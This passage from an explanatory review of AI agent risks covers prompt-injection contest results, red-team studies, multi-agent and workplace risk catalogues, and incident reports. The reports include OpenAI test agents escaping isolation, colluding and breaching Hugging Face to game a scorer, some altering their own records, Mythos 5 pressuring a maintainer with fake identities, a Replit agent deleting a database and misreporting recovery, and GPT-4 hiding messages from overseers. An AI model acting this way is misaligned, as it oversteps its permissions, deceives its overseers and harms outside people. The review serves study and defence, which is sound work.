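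After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Attackers hijacked every model, least often Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). They succeeded at least once against Opus in 13 of the main rounds' 37 scenarios, and against Gemini in all 37.

Attacks also succeeded more often against agents that called tools directly (4.8% of the time) than against agents that operated a screen (3.1%) or coding agents (2.5%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they based on real transcripts, may have looked more like the material in the models' safety training.

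More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, the link between capability and resistance to attacks was weak and not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

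The test conditions differed from everyday use, so these figures don't give the chance that an agent in everyday use will be hijacked. The attackers could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, and the organisers had asked companies to switch off the filters that normally screen for attacks. But each attacker had only one turn, so nobody could adapt an attack to the agent's response.

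Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. This is reasonable for an average attempt, but a practised attacker would not be limited to average attempts. Attacks that had already worked on Claude and GPT models succeeded at least half the time when the researchers reran them on the same models. The 44 sampled attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. One template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only minor changes of wording, so an attacker with such a template does not need hundreds of attempts.

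The models in the competition are now about a year old. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a newer model, Gray Swan held further rounds up to August 2026. It has since opened a bug bounty, a contest with prizes for finding flaws, in which people attack agents inside software that companies ship.

No test of comparable size covers the whole of either catalogue. In *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026) report a broader test for the security company Enkrypt AI. They tested two agents, a restaurant receptionist and a stock adviser, with 120 automated scenarios in each of seven risk areas based on OWASP's work. The average risk score for "governance", which covers agents that optimise a stand-in for their real objective, was 56%. But the team had replaced any scenario that drew no worrying response from a baseline agent, which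 pushes scores up. The scores also measure failures against a checklist, so they are not comparable with the competition's success rates.

Some of the risks are hard to detect from a single message, however good the filter. The filter in *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, reads one user request or one agent response at a time, and its categories cover six of OWASP's ten entries. It leaves out threats such as cascading failures, interference with messages between agents, and tampered components.

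### Harm without an attacker

Both catalogues include some failures that need no attacker. OWASP's cascade can start with a mistake by a security agent. OWASP's example of a rogue agent is a coding agent that invented a maintenance task and deleted a company's production database. In one of Microsoft's scenarios, an agent that adds entries to a database runs short of space and deletes the existing entries to make room. In another, a user discussing a single record says to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table.

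Even so, the catalogues focus mostly on attackers. Sotiropoulos's overview describes rogue agents as "compromised or malicious" and compares them to insider threats, and all seven categories Microsoft added in 2026 concern something an attacker does or can exploit.

OWASP has since argued that AI safety and AI security cannot be separate disciplines once a system has autonomy and tools, according to *OWASP Releases AI Security Report to Empower Security Professionals with New Tools*, an article on the website Cyber Security News. For example, the records in the deleted database are gone whether the cause was a planted instruction or a misunderstanding, and restricting the agent's power to delete would help in both cases.

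Slow social harms fit less well into security catalogues, because a threat model starts with one system and its boundaries. For example, nobody has stolen the biased hiring agent's data, altered its instructions or stopped it from working, so it has not suffered a security failure as Microsoft defines the term. Microsoft's safety categories would at least prompt the firm to look for bias, though the firm's own records may be too few to reveal any.

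The loss of know-how is the closest thing to a slow harm in Microsoft's list. In its scenario, a company hands its financial record-keeping to an agent, the agent's provider goes out of business, and nobody at the company knows how to produce the accounts. This harm is serious, but it falls on the company that chose to use the agent and could have planned for it. Bryan and colleagues acknowledge that their list is not exhaustive and not every failure applies to every agent. They also left out failures that an agent inherits from its underlying model, unless acting as an agent adds something new to them. None of these limits concerns harm that builds up across many companies' agents.

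## Which risks arise among groups of agents and in workplaces?

Some harms appear only when agents interact with one another. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) covers these risks in one short entry. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is a catalogue devoted to them, and it excludes risks that could arise in much the same way from a single AI system.

### Too little cooperation, or too much

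The catalogue lists three failure modes, which depend on what each agent is trying to achieve and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

In *miscoordination*, agents share a goal but pursue it in ways that clash. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Either rule works if everybody follows it. Together, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, whereas copies without this training failed in two. This kind of failure should become rarer as agents get better at communicating, though they will not always have time to agree on a rule.

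*Conflict* here means any case in which agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for another. For example, an AI assistant might reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. If many assistants did this, restaurants would appear fully booked even though many of their tables were empty.

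*Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want. In 2017, many German petrol stations began using software that set prices automatically, based on data such as competitors' prices and the weather. Profit margins rose by 9% at stations with competitors, and by 28% in markets with only two stations. A program that learns from results can come to collude without being told to, because it can learn that undercutting a rival provokes a price cut in return and that both earn more if neither undercuts the other.

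The petrol prices are an observed case, and so is the 2010 flash crash, in which the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that fast trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The driving test is an experiment, and the restaurant bookings are hypothetical. Both observed cases involve pricing or trading programs much simpler than today's agents. They are good evidence that the mechanisms can operate in real markets, but they don't show how often agents built on language models would behave this way.

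Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, which are conditions that can lead to any of the three failures:

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that another needs to know | In a simulated market, an agent trained for profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent or connection alters the whole group | GPT-3.5 answered 96% of factual questions correctly from original news articles, but under 60% after eight AI rewrites |
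| Selection pressures | Training or users' choices favour harmful traits | Over simulated generations, groups of GPT-4 agents cooperated less and less |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that react to one another create feedback loops | The 2010 flash crash |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make promises that others can rely on | Two agents pass up a deal that would benefit both |
| Emergent agency | A group has an ability or goal that none of its members has | Models that are safe individually complete a harmful task together |
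| Multi-agent security | Groups give attackers new targets and methods | One doctored image spread malicious instructions through an experimental network of up to a million agents |

Some of these factors would also make agents harder to oversee. In one experiment, GPT-4 passed a hidden message to another model in 26% of attempts without an equally capable overseer noticing. Even a complete log of that conversation would not show what the models had communicated.

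### Nobody's job to check

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave as safely in a team as they do alone. They asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders.

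The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Meeting both goals was impossible, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. The results therefore showed which goal the agents had given up.

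The researchers ran most versions of the test about 30 times on each of five Claude models from Anthropic. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles, many of which were misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A company could not have predicted the gap on either task by testing a single agent, or even by testing a team on the other task.

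Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Each coder was responsible for one part of the program. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on patient data, and so less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they discovered this, they were also less likely to fix it.

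To measure the effect, the researchers had a Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Controlling for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. This is strong evidence, although the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. It did have to support them with quotations. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

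Staying within an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that interferes with other people's work can also do damage. The most reliable remedy was to assign safety to someone as a task. The project manager wrote a document of safety requirements for the whole system, then named one coder as safety lead with the power to change any file. This raised the sepsis score 32 points above an ordinary team's. The document seems to have helped by making coders more cautious, because it did not lead them to test more. Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

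The remedy was less complete on the news task, where teams using Opus 4.6 still scored 8 points below the single agent. In a third test, teams wrote consulting proposals for clients, some of whom wanted help with dubious projects such as evading sanctions. An ethics lead with authority over the team raised the ethics scores of Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent's. All these results come from Claude models, so the remedies still need testing on other models.

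### One agent each, or one for everyone

Those teams had a common employer. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that act for different people who need the same limited resource. They compared a team with one agent per user against a single coordinator that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in four settings. The team did worse in every setting, as these figures for Claude Opus 5 show:

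- *A shared computing budget.* Between 4 and 16 researchers each had jobs to run overnight. The coordinator completed jobs worth 64% of the best possible total, and the team 30%.
- *A queue for software changes.* Four programmers needed to get fixes into a shared product before a deadline. The coordinator achieved 92% of the best possible value and the team 81%.
- *A full clinic calendar.* An urgent patient needed an appointment, and whoever lost theirs needed a new one. The coordinator managed both in 84% of cases and the team in about 70%.
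- *A group order or booking.* One user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team.

Agents in these teams could send one another messages. When they couldn't, teams did far worse on the computing budget and the group orders. In the clinic, however, Opus 5 teams did better without messaging, perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes.

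Different settings produced different failures. In the computing-budget setting, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent. These runs usually had higher total scores, so a high total could hide harm to a user whose job was cancelled.

In the group orders, other agents had sent the special request to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of completed runs. But the request was in that agent's working context at the time of the order in only 47–67% of those runs. A log of sent messages would therefore give the false impression that the agent had taken the request into account.

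Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed orders with a rule that blocked an agent from checking out until it had read its messages. Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with about 46% of reruns with no changes. Letting only a team leader check out made almost no difference. A leader did help with the computing budget, where the main problem was that nobody set priorities. In the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients and following up on information raised the success rate for Opus 5 teams to 95%, well above the coordinator's.

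The setup of the comparison favors the coordinator, which sees every user's request and can act on all of them. People with competing interests may not want to share that much with one agent. In open settings, there may also be nobody who can appoint a leader. Agents with a common goal can still be unsafe, as Paliskara and colleagues note of those that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

### A catalogue built from job descriptions

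Agents can also cause harm through their effect on the people who work with them. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) wanted to include harms that develop too slowly to produce an incident report. For instance, a doctor who gradually gets worse at diagnosis may never appear in a database of AI failures.

The researchers took 2,078 tasks that people do on computers from O\*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks in hundreds of jobs. For each task, they asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for up to five scenarios in which an agent caused harm. They instructed the model to consider the technology, people's interaction with it, and its wider effects, and to label how severe each risk was and whether the agent was assisting a worker or replacing one.

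This produced 8,356 scenarios. The researchers added 222 workplace incidents from three public databases and 11 cases from a live red-teaming study. They sorted everything into an existing taxonomy of risks from generative AI, and created new categories and subcategories for what did not fit. The result has 15 categories. The table shows 14 of them, with their shares of the generated scenarios:

| Type of risk | Categories |
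|---|---|
| Agent execution | Erroneous actions (30.6%), defective outputs (8.0%), discriminatory outcomes (4.2%), manipulative behaviour (0.1%) |
| Human | Capability erosion (21.3%), physical risks (5.6%), psychological and social risks (4.1%), employment displacement (1.0%) |
| Organisational | Operational failures (8.9%), reputational risks (6.2%), financial losses (5.8%), strategic failures (3.5%) |
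| Societal | Risks to the functioning of society (0.4%), environmental and ecosystem risks (0.4%) |

The remaining category, geopolitical and security risks, came entirely from recorded incidents.

Most erroneous actions involve an agent misreading a situation or giving bad advice. Capability erosion mainly means that workers stop questioning and checking what the agent produces. In both categories, the agent usually assists a worker, as it does in 97% of the capability-erosion scenarios. Scenarios in which the agent replaces the worker more often involve financial losses or failed operations. La Malfa and colleagues therefore recommend audit trails and automatic safeguards for agents that work alone. For agents that assist people, they recommend regular tests of workers' skills and a protected right to overrule the agent.

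They conclude that most workplace risks come from how agents and people work together, but their own labels support a slightly weaker claim. Combining the figures for all the categories shows that human interaction is the largest source, but it accounts for less than half of the scenarios (about 47%, compared with 37% for the technology itself).

### Twenty researchers against six agents

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) report the 11 live cases in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six agents using OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to tools, memory and messaging services. The agents had email accounts, could run commands on their own virtual computers, and talked to people and to one another on the chat service Discord. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with the agents and trying to make them fail.

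Several agents obeyed people who had no authority over them. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number mentioned in an email, but handed over the entire email, including the number. A researcher adopted the display name of an agent's owner, opened a new private chat, and got the agent to delete its own memory files. In a later test, someone impersonating the owner got an agent to email a false accusation to its contacts.

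In a subtler attack, a researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a set of rules stored in an online document. The researcher, who could still edit the document, then added rules that led the agent to try to shut down other agents and to remove people from the chat server.

Some agents went much too far to satisfy a request. One wiped its email setup to protect a secret and reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still on the mail provider's server. When a researcher complained that the same agent had named them in public, the agent deleted names from its memory and agreed to leave the chat server. Two agents talked to each other for at least nine days after a researcher told each to reply to the other. In other cases, about ten large emails overwhelmed a mail server, and a Chinese model provider's system cut off answers on politically sensitive topics.

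In the last case, one agent taught another to download research papers. This was mostly a success, but La Malfa and colleagues count all 11 cases as failures. Some attacks did not work, including more than 14 variations on a message with fake administrator commands. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that serious weaknesses exist, which takes only one example of each, and did not try to estimate how common they are.

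### Can a model's scenarios count as evidence?

La Malfa and colleagues asked 45 workers in ten jobs to rate scenarios from their own line of work. The average plausibility score was 4.03 out of 5. Workers in the same job rated the same ten scenarios, so the 450 ratings seem to cover only about 100 different ones. A Google model rated the full set and gave an average of 4.81.

In another test, 26 workers used the taxonomy to classify risks. They found it slightly easier to use than the older one it extends, with average scores of 5.75 and 5.46 out of 7. They preferred the new taxonomy in 54 comparisons and the old one in 30, with 46 ties.

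These tests show that the scenarios are believable and the categories usable, but they cannot show that the harms are happening. The Google model's rating adds little evidence, since a model can rate a scenario as plausible just because its training text contained many similar ones. It gave the scenarios only 1.80 out of 5 for originality, and La Malfa and colleagues suggest that it was recognising familiar patterns.

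They defend the scenarios as a way to anticipate risks, citing the workers' ratings and the real cases as support. They caution that the percentages describe their collection, not how often harm occurs in real workplaces. The choice of tasks, prompt and model may have affected the pattern, and they call for field studies and comparison with incident reports.

That answer is reasonable, but it weakens the main finding. The large share of risks from human interaction may partly reflect a prompt that asked for them, and real cases make up less than 3% of the combined collection. The model also produced no geopolitical or security scenarios, a gap that only the added real incidents revealed.

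The scenarios are still useful as a list of things to check. Older research into automation also supports taking capability erosion seriously. It warned that when a system is reliable, people lose practice in the skills they need when it fails. An employer could test for this by having staff handle some cases without the agent and comparing their work over time.

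## What have incidents with agents shown?

Incident reports describe things that have already gone wrong, so nobody has to rate how plausible they are. Agents have deleted a user's data by accident, carried out hacking for spies, and attacked outsiders without anyone asking them to. The best-documented cases differ in what caused them, who noticed first and how quickly, and what records investigators had.

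### An accident and a spying campaign

In July 2025, the technology investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the app's live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin discovered the loss himself while working with the agent, and posted screenshots of the conversation. The agent wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to keep development databases separate from live ones.

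Much of the public record consists of what the agent wrote afterwards, including a statement that it had "panicked". The agent's account is weak evidence about the cause, because a model generates an explanation of its behaviour in the same way as any other text, and this agent's statement about restoring the data was false.

Anthropic discovered the misuse case in September 2025, when it was monitoring its own service and detected suspicious activity in Claude Code, its coding agent. It reported in November that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the agent to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers had presented the work as legitimate security testing and split it into harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions in each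 operation. The company spent about ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts and notifying victims.

The case only partly supports the early worry about unskilled attackers, because these attackers were probably already skilled. Anthropic could investigate because they used a model running on its own service rather than one they had downloaded.

### The victim's own AI tool

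In late October 2026, thieves took cryptocurrency worth $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), the operation began in June. The hackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to compromise two engineers' computers, then drained the funds through a third engineer's computer. Binance detected the theft the same day and tried to freeze withdrawals, but money was still leaving nearly four hours after the first theft. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers.

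By Binance's own account, the hackers also used an AI tool that belonged to the company (Betz, 2026, *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto*). The security executive Ori Segal, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, argued that this tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the theft is better evidence about ordinary security than about agents. It still shows that a company's own AI tool can become part of an attack on it, though nobody can say how much of the loss to attribute to the tool.

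### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a known flaw in a program and must use it to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full ability. It intended to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but they got past both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

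According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of the processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used someone's account at another service, which the report does not name.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part, but of the 533 that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before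 the attack began, over 90% joined. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task, and that they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Impossible tasks made matters worse. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

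The two reports give different motives for the attack. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers. By their account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues believe OpenAI never had such a check. Their explanation of the attack is more convincing, since agents that could already produce the answers had little reason to steal them.

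### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI's report lists several occasions on which its staff noticed something wrong:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging unauthorised messages, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an internal service fails, staff find that agents had taken administrator control of it, and shut it down |
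| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible |
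| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it to its own agents. While following up an alert about something else, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after its own investigation, which had also turned up the name of an OpenAI system. The connection became clear only when the two companies compared their records.

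Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also says the leaders who handle incidents did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication in early July.

### The monitoring that was not running

OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out while it works, but it had focused on staff's use of coding agents and not on research tests such as ExploitGym. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the initial activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

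The tests also ran without several safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. One is a filter for dangerous hacking, which OpenAI says would have flagged the models' output. Another, auto-review, has a second model check risky actions before the agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tested. The instructions and scaffolding used in the company's coding product could also reduce models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task to less than 1% of its level without them.

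These claims are plausible, but OpenAI made them after it knew what to look for, and we cannot tell from them how many false alarms the same systems would raise. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. On 27 June, staff had an alert, knew which test was responsible and let it continue. OpenAI has since told its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

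### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI set the period for the outside investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. Almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The investigators did not examine the agents' behaviour in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of the company's safeguards and response. The only explanation of why the warnings did not prevent the breach therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

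The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, spoke in some depth with nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning. They estimate that this covered just over 90% of the agents' relevant activity, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model. Some agents had altered parts of their own records, although the investigators found only small-scale cases.

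The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though it was one of the two models involved. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable because the investigators could check them against two sets of records, but their descriptions of why agents acted as they did are less reliable.

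OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that, except where noted, this did not affect anything important to their conclusions. OpenAI's own report omits the prompt it gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The outside report partly fills this gap by stating that the instructions clearly told the agents to use only the intended flaw, which makes it hard to blame the attack on a vague request.

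### A British test reaches real people

One week after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered an incident of its own. It had set agents a challenge on a simulated network, with the developers' safeguards against hacking switched off. Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools.

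On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. By then the unauthorised behaviour had been going on for up to three days. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes the delay to its reliance on general security monitoring, which detected the traffic only after the fact, and nobody had built monitoring to watch the test as it ran.

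The institute then reviewed all 122 runs, which involved seven models. It found 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert.

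The test itself partly explains this behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders. But AISI found similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

In October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of whether the model's *alignment* had failed. AISI (2026) uses this term for whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the scenario in a simulated environment to test one possible defence of Mythos 5, that it thought the people it targeted were part of the simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were not real, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also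 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

The second result weakens the defence considerably, although it comes from replays in which the targets really were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other companies' models. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

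Anthropic also criticised its model, finding severe overreach and dishonesty, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, and both found that newer models behaved better. They disagree about the reason for the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It may come from better training, or the newer models may be more aware of being tested. If awareness is the reason, the results would be a poor guide to how those models behave in ordinary use.

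### How often does this happen?

Like the live tests by Shapira and colleagues, these cases show that certain failures are possible but not how common they are. A good report can also explain why nobody stopped the failure sooner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) were affected, but this figure applies to one difficult challenge with safeguards off and internet access on. The runs were also not independent, since some agents used things that earlier ones had left online. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

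Developers can better estimate how often incidents happen by searching their stored records. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this scan missed a set of transcripts. Staff found a fourth incident, from January 2026, only in August, while gathering material for METR. In all four cases, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

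Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring about the transcripts searched, but dividing four by 481 million would understate the risk, because many of the agents had no access to outside systems. A useful rate would count only the runs in which an agent could have attacked such a system, and would allow for incidents that the search missed.

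AISI has begun a similar search and had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Such searches are possible only if someone has kept the transcripts.

### What incident databases add

Incident databases collect cases from many organisations, which makes shared causes easier to spot. For example, the OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic incidents all happened in cybersecurity tests with safeguards switched off. Together they point to a risky way of testing that was common across the field, whereas a reader of only one report might blame that company's model or a careless team. Databases can also reveal gaps in a catalogue of risks, as they did for La Malfa and colleagues.

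The quality of each incident entry depends on what was public when it was written. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry on the Hugging Face breach, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, with an AI-generated summary. The entry names GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model that did most of the damage, and it states that no customer data was stolen. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's August report, which describes agents taking rows from private datasets and a large private file from a user's account. Anyone who counts or classifies incidents from early summaries will repeat errors like these.

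Selection bias is a bigger problem. The OECD's monitor draws on news coverage, and journalists are more likely to cover a dramatic failure at a famous company than a small firm's lost files. A rise in entries could mean that agents are failing more often, that more people are using them, or that reporters are more interested. Databases can also easily overlook slow harms, such as fading skills, and near misses. If the maintainer in the AISI case had rejected the code without comment and nobody had been watching the network, there might have been no entry.

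Organisations that keep good records and publish their failures will also look worse than those that do neither. Disclosure brings bad press and, for OpenAI and Anthropic, questions from regulators. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. They say this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

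## How do the catalogues compare in scope and in evidence?

At least 74 published catalogues of AI risk can be used to classify an incident. Some cover only attacks on agents, while others are meant to cover every harm that any AI system could cause. They also differ in how much they rely on observation and how much on reasoning.

### A catalogue of catalogues

The count of 74 comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The AI Risk Repository* and have since updated. Their searches and first consultations with experts found 17,288 documents. They screened 7,945, stopping when machine-learning software indicated the rest were unlikely to be relevant. They read 91 in full and kept 43. Later expert recommendations had brought the total to 74 by December 2025. About a third are peer-reviewed articles, another third are preprints,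 and the rest are reports and conference papers.

The team copied out all 1,725 risk categories in these documents and sorted them in two ways. A *causal taxonomy* records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the result was expected from pursuing a goal, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. A *domain taxonomy* sorts risks into seven areas of harm, such as discrimination, misinformation and malicious use.

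The team put about a fifth of the risks it coded by cause under "other", either because the source was unclear about who caused the harm or because a person and an AI system caused it together. Many harms from agents also have a human cause, such as a worker who stops checking the agent's output.

Only about five of the 74 documents (7%) cover risks from several AI systems interacting. This figure measures how much has been written about the risk and is a poor guide to how likely the risk is. An imagined harm and a measured harm each count as one entry. A few of the source documents start from real cases. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists nine additions, including a taxonomy built from 499 incidents with generative AI and another from 135 incidents with chatbots.

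### Seven catalogues side by side

The table compares the repository with the main catalogues of risks from agents.

| Catalogue | What it classifies | Causes | Time scale | Who is harmed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, 2023 | Systems and their effects on society | Malfunction, structural change | Mostly slow | Communities, the public | Argument, with examples from simpler systems |
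| Chan and colleagues, 2024 | Agents in use | Misuse, malfunction, structural change | Immediate to very slow | Users, outsiders, the public | Argument, with hypothetical cases |
| OWASP | One system or several connected ones | Mostly attack, some malfunction | Immediate, or weeks for poisoned memory | Mainly the organisation running the agent, and its users | Expert judgement, with real cases for six of ten entries |
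| Microsoft | One system or several connected ones | Attack, malfunction | Mostly immediate | The organisation, its users, sometimes society | Threat modelling, interviews, an experiment, a year of red-team attacks |
| Hammond and colleagues | Groups of agents | Clashing or unwanted cooperation, attack | Minutes to years | Users, markets, the public | Argument, experiments, cases with simpler programs |
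| La Malfa and colleagues | Workplaces | Malfunction, overreliance, structural change | Immediate errors, gradual loss of skill | Workers, employers, society | Mostly generated scenarios, some incidents and live tests |
| Slattery and colleagues | All AI, from models to society | All of the above | Before or after deployment | Anyone | Literature review |

The best-tested catalogues cover fast failures in single systems, while those covering slow harm to society rely mostly on argument. This is partly because slow harms take longer to study. A red team can attack an email assistant in an afternoon, but a study of whether accountants lose their skills has to last for years. Limited evidence is therefore less reason to doubt a slow harm than a fast one, which researchers should have been able to demonstrate by now.

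The repository's timing labels are too coarse to separate sudden harms from gradual ones. A payment misdirected in a second and a skill lost over a decade get the same label because both happen after deployment.

### One incident under three catalogues

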